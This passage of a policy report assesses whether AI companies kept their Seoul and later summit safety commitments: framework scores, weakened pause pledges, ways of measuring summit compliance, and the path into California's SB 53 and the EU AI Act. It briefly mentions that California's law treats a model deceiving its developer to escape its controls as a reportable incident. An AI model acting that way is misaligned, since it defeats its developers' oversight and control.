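The percentages measure each company's framework against what SaferAI would expect from a mature high-risk industry, not how much of the Seoul text the company obeyed. Anthropic's 34 per cent means that its framework had about a third of what SaferAI would expect. AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices of that standard, but better frameworks are clearly possible. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from the other frameworks would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18. Some of those passages come from less prominent developers. For example, G42 promises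 annual external audits and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills.

The detailed marks are more useful for checking the Seoul commitments. Companies had agreed to explain how they would decide whether to proceed with a model, and ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent on this. They had also agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, but every company scored below 25 per cent on this, mostly because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent, since most companies described research they hoped to do rather than precautions they would take.

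Both sets of scores have limits. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. SaferAI also scored companies' written commitments, which companies don't always keep. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without publishing the test results its framework had promised. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the grades penalise open models, which let each business build in the safety controls it needs.

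The institute also graded two Chinese companies that never signed the Seoul commitments. For safety frameworks, Alibaba received a D−, the same grade as Z.ai, which had signed, and DeepSeek received an F, the same as Mistral, another signatory. Signing evidently made little difference to companies that did not publish a framework.

Company reporting is similarly patchy under the G7's Hiroshima process, whose code of conduct the Seoul leaders endorsed. Of the six companies in the index based in G7 countries, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed a report, and Meta, xAI and Mistral had not.

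### Promises that companies loosened

The companies' strongest promise at Seoul was to stop if they could not control a model's risks. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of three companies' frameworks:

- xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards. In the August version the company said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. It also removed specific capability thresholds from the draft, which Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded in tests of hacking ability.
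- Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI that sped up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. It replaced the figure with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also allowed itself to take account of how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models.
- Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026.

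At Seoul, companies had reserved the right to change their approach if they published their reasons. Anthropic followed this procedure and explained its changes at length, but its new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which does not depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

The best defence of the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. Treating safety as a joint good is reasonable, but it isn't what the companies promised in 2024. They also have not defined what would trigger a pause or who would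 decide when it ended.

A company can simplify its public document and keep its internal rules, so weaker wording doesn't always mean weaker precautions. The documents also change often. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and four more between February and May 2026. Anyone checking whether the company kept to its policy must first find out which version applied at the time.

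### New Delhi and the Paris Call so far

Little in the New Delhi Declaration can be judged as kept or broken, because the initiatives attached to it have no deadlines. The companies' separate promises on usage findings and neglected languages are easier to check.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and campaign groups, promised in *Building Momentum* to track progress on commitments from all the summits before the next one, in Geneva in 2027. The offer is useful because the series has no permanent staff to do this. In a July 2026 update to their work on the summits, Velasco and colleagues argue that the series has less effect on policy because its structures are informal, each host sets its own agenda and the secretariat is ad hoc. A new host can easily let the last host's promises lapse, as France did with the Seoul thresholds.

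In early December 2026, the Paris Call was less than four weeks old, far too recent to judge whether its signatories had kept their promises. Earlier that year, one signatory, OpenAI, told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Another, Mistral, had published neither a policy on reporting incidents to governments nor a full whistleblower policy. If this is still true a year later, the Call will probably have had little influence on those two companies.

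To judge whether governments have kept their promise to offer channels for whistleblowers, we also need to know what they offered before it. A 2019 directive already requires EU countries to protect workers who report many kinds of wrongdoing, so France, Finland and the Netherlands could keep at least part of this promise without doing anything new. A better test would be whether Sierra Leone or Canada creates a channel that people at AI companies can use.

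### Would they have done it anyway?

Researchers have measured compliance with promises made at other summits for decades. The best-known scores come from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. After each summit, it picks a sample of commitments and scores every member on each one, giving +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. It then converts the average score to a percentage, with −1 as 0 per cent and +1 as 100 per cent.

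If four of seven governments keep a promise (+1 each), two keep it partly (0) and one ignores it (−1), the average is about 0.43, which converts to a score of 71 per cent. Over the years, G7 members have averaged roughly 75 per cent and G20 members a little over 70 per cent. This is a respectable record for promises that no court enforces, though partial compliance counts as 50 per cent and the results depend partly on which commitments the researchers choose.

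The main weakness is that a high score doesn't show that the summit caused anything. A finance minister who has already budgeted for a new hospital programme can announce it at a summit and comply perfectly. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in 1996, writing that states often comply because treaties require little more than the states would have done without them.

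Comparing signatories with non-signatories doesn't fully show whether signing made a difference, because those who sign may already be more willing to do what they promise. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that this explained much of the apparent effect of an International Monetary Fund rule on free payments between countries. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied by comparing countries that had been similar before some of them accepted the rule, and still found an effect. Both studies examined a binding obligation, so a voluntary declaration might well have less effect.

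The Seoul commitments allow a rough version of this test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before they signed, so their frameworks are weak evidence of the summit's influence. Of the other 17 signatories, nine later published frameworks, two published something partial and six published nothing. The commitments may have changed the behaviour of up to nine companies, about half of those without an earlier framework. The true number could be lower, since some of the nine may have expected laws to require a framework soon or may have copied their competitors.

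The network of institutes is easier to trace to a declaration. Governments could have built it without the Seoul summit, but its founders wrote that they were building on the Seoul text. The scientific report probably also exists because of Bletchley, since the governments there commissioned it and nobody had been planning a similar report backed by so many countries.

### From the Seoul commitments to California law

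A declaration can also have effects after its signatories stop following it. Officials can copy its ideas into a law, an engineering standard or the mandate of a new institution, and these may then bind companies that never signed the declaration.

A few companies began writing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to METR, and the Seoul commitments gave these documents a common outline eight months later. By the time legislators began writing rules for frontier AI, they had examples from a dozen companies.

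The EU adopted the idea in its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the greatest risks must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the whole code, xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has declined to sign.

California went further with SB 53, signed in September 2025. Large frontier developers must publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. State legislators used the existing voluntary practice as a reason for this legal duty, writing in their findings that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice but that not all of them reported enough. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the governments at Seoul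 had left out.

Legislators have also turned other summit themes into legal duties. The Seoul ministers worried about models that deceive people, and California's list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Developers have 15 days to report such an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both laws require a company to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

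The Seoul commitments were only one cause of these laws. The EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021, and California's legislators had their own reasons to act. The summit probably contributed by spreading a practice from three companies to a dozen and giving it a standard form, which made it easier to write into law.

It also passed on a weakness. California fines a company for breaking its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation, and it would be hard to prove that a developer had broken a promise that only says what it "may" do. The law could therefore encourage the vague wording that led to the frameworks' low scores. The EU is better protected against this because its code sets criteria for what a framework must contain.

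Declarations can also delay laws if governments treat a company's promise as a reason not to regulate. Axios, reporting on the companies' retreat, observed that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. A company that abandons a voluntary pledge to pause will probably face only criticism, unless it operates somewhere with a law like California's.
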